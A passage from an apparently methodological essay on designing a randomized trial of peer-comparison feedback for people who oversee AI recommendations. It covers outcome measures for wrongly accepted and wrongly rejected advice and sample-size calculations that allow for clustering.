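The difference between the first two groups would show what personal results add to the effect of being observed, and the difference between the last two would show what the peer comparison adds. If there is money for only two groups, it makes sense to compare a group that is only measured with one that receives the full peer comparison. That would show whether the programme works, but not which part matters.

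The two main outcomes should be how often people accept wrong advice and how often they reject correct advice. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) likewise concludes that a test of people working with AI must measure both whether they catch its errors and whether they leave its correct output alone. Feedback should count as successful only if acceptance of wrong advice clearly falls and the trial can rule out a rise in needless rejections large enough to cancel the benefit. Finding no significant difference in rejections isn't enough to rule that out, as Yan's experiment shows.

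The trial should measure burnout and AI use to check for harms. It could reuse the burnout questions from UCLA and, where AI is optional, count how often people open it. Experts who don't know which group an overseer was in should also review a sample of real cases, because overseers might learn to catch only planted errors. A final test six months after the reports stop would show whether any gain lasts.

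### How many overseers it needs

Suppose overseers catch 50% of wrong recommendations and the researchers want to detect a rise to 60%. With 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of this size) and the usual 5% significance level, the number of decisions needed in each group is:

7.84 × [0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4] / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 384

This number would be correct if every decision came from a different person. But each overseer makes several decisions, and these resemble each other because some people are more careful than others. With 20 seeded errors per overseer and an intraclass correlation of 0.1, the required number of decisions rises by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, to about 1,114 per group, or 56 overseers. Researchers who ignored the correlation would recruit only 20 overseers per group and have about a 39% chance of detecting the effect.

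Randomizing whole units increases the multiplier further, because people who work together also tend to make similar decisions. If each unit has eight overseers and the correlation between decisions by different people in the same unit is 0.02, the multiplier rises from 2.9 to 5.7.

| Rise in errors caught | Overseers per group, randomized individually | Overseers per group, randomized in units of eight |
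|---|---|---|
| 50% to 60% | 56 | 112 (14 units) |
| 50% to 55% | 227 | 448 (56 units) |
| 50% to 52.5% | 909 | 1,792 (224 units) |

The last row matters most, because a realistic gain from feedback is 0.5 to 2.5 percentage points. A trial with 56 individually randomized overseers per group would have only about a 10% chance of detecting a gain of 2.5 points, so a null result would be little evidence against a gain of that size.

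The silent baseline test can reduce the number of units a trial needs, because researchers can adjust for how well each unit did before the feedback. If people's underlying rates didn't change between the tests, this would cut the 224 units per group to about 65. Rates will change somewhat, so the real reduction would be smaller. A single hospital still couldn't run such a trial, but a national screening programme might be able to. It could then keep testing new versions of the report against the current one and adopt whichever worked better, an arrangement that Ivers and Foy call an implementation laboratory.

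Needless rejections are also difficult to measure precisely. In the trial with 14 units per group, if each overseer judged 100 correct recommendations and rejected about 3% of them, the estimated change in that rate would have a margin of error of about 2.2 percentage points. When the AI errs in 5% of cases and a missed error is ten times as harmful as a needless rejection, the rate of needless rejections would have to rise by 5.3 points to cancel a ten-point gain in the share of errors caught. The trial could probably rule out a rise that large. If the two mistakes are instead equally harmful, a rise of about half a point would cancel the gain, and the trial could not show whether the feedback had helped or done harm.
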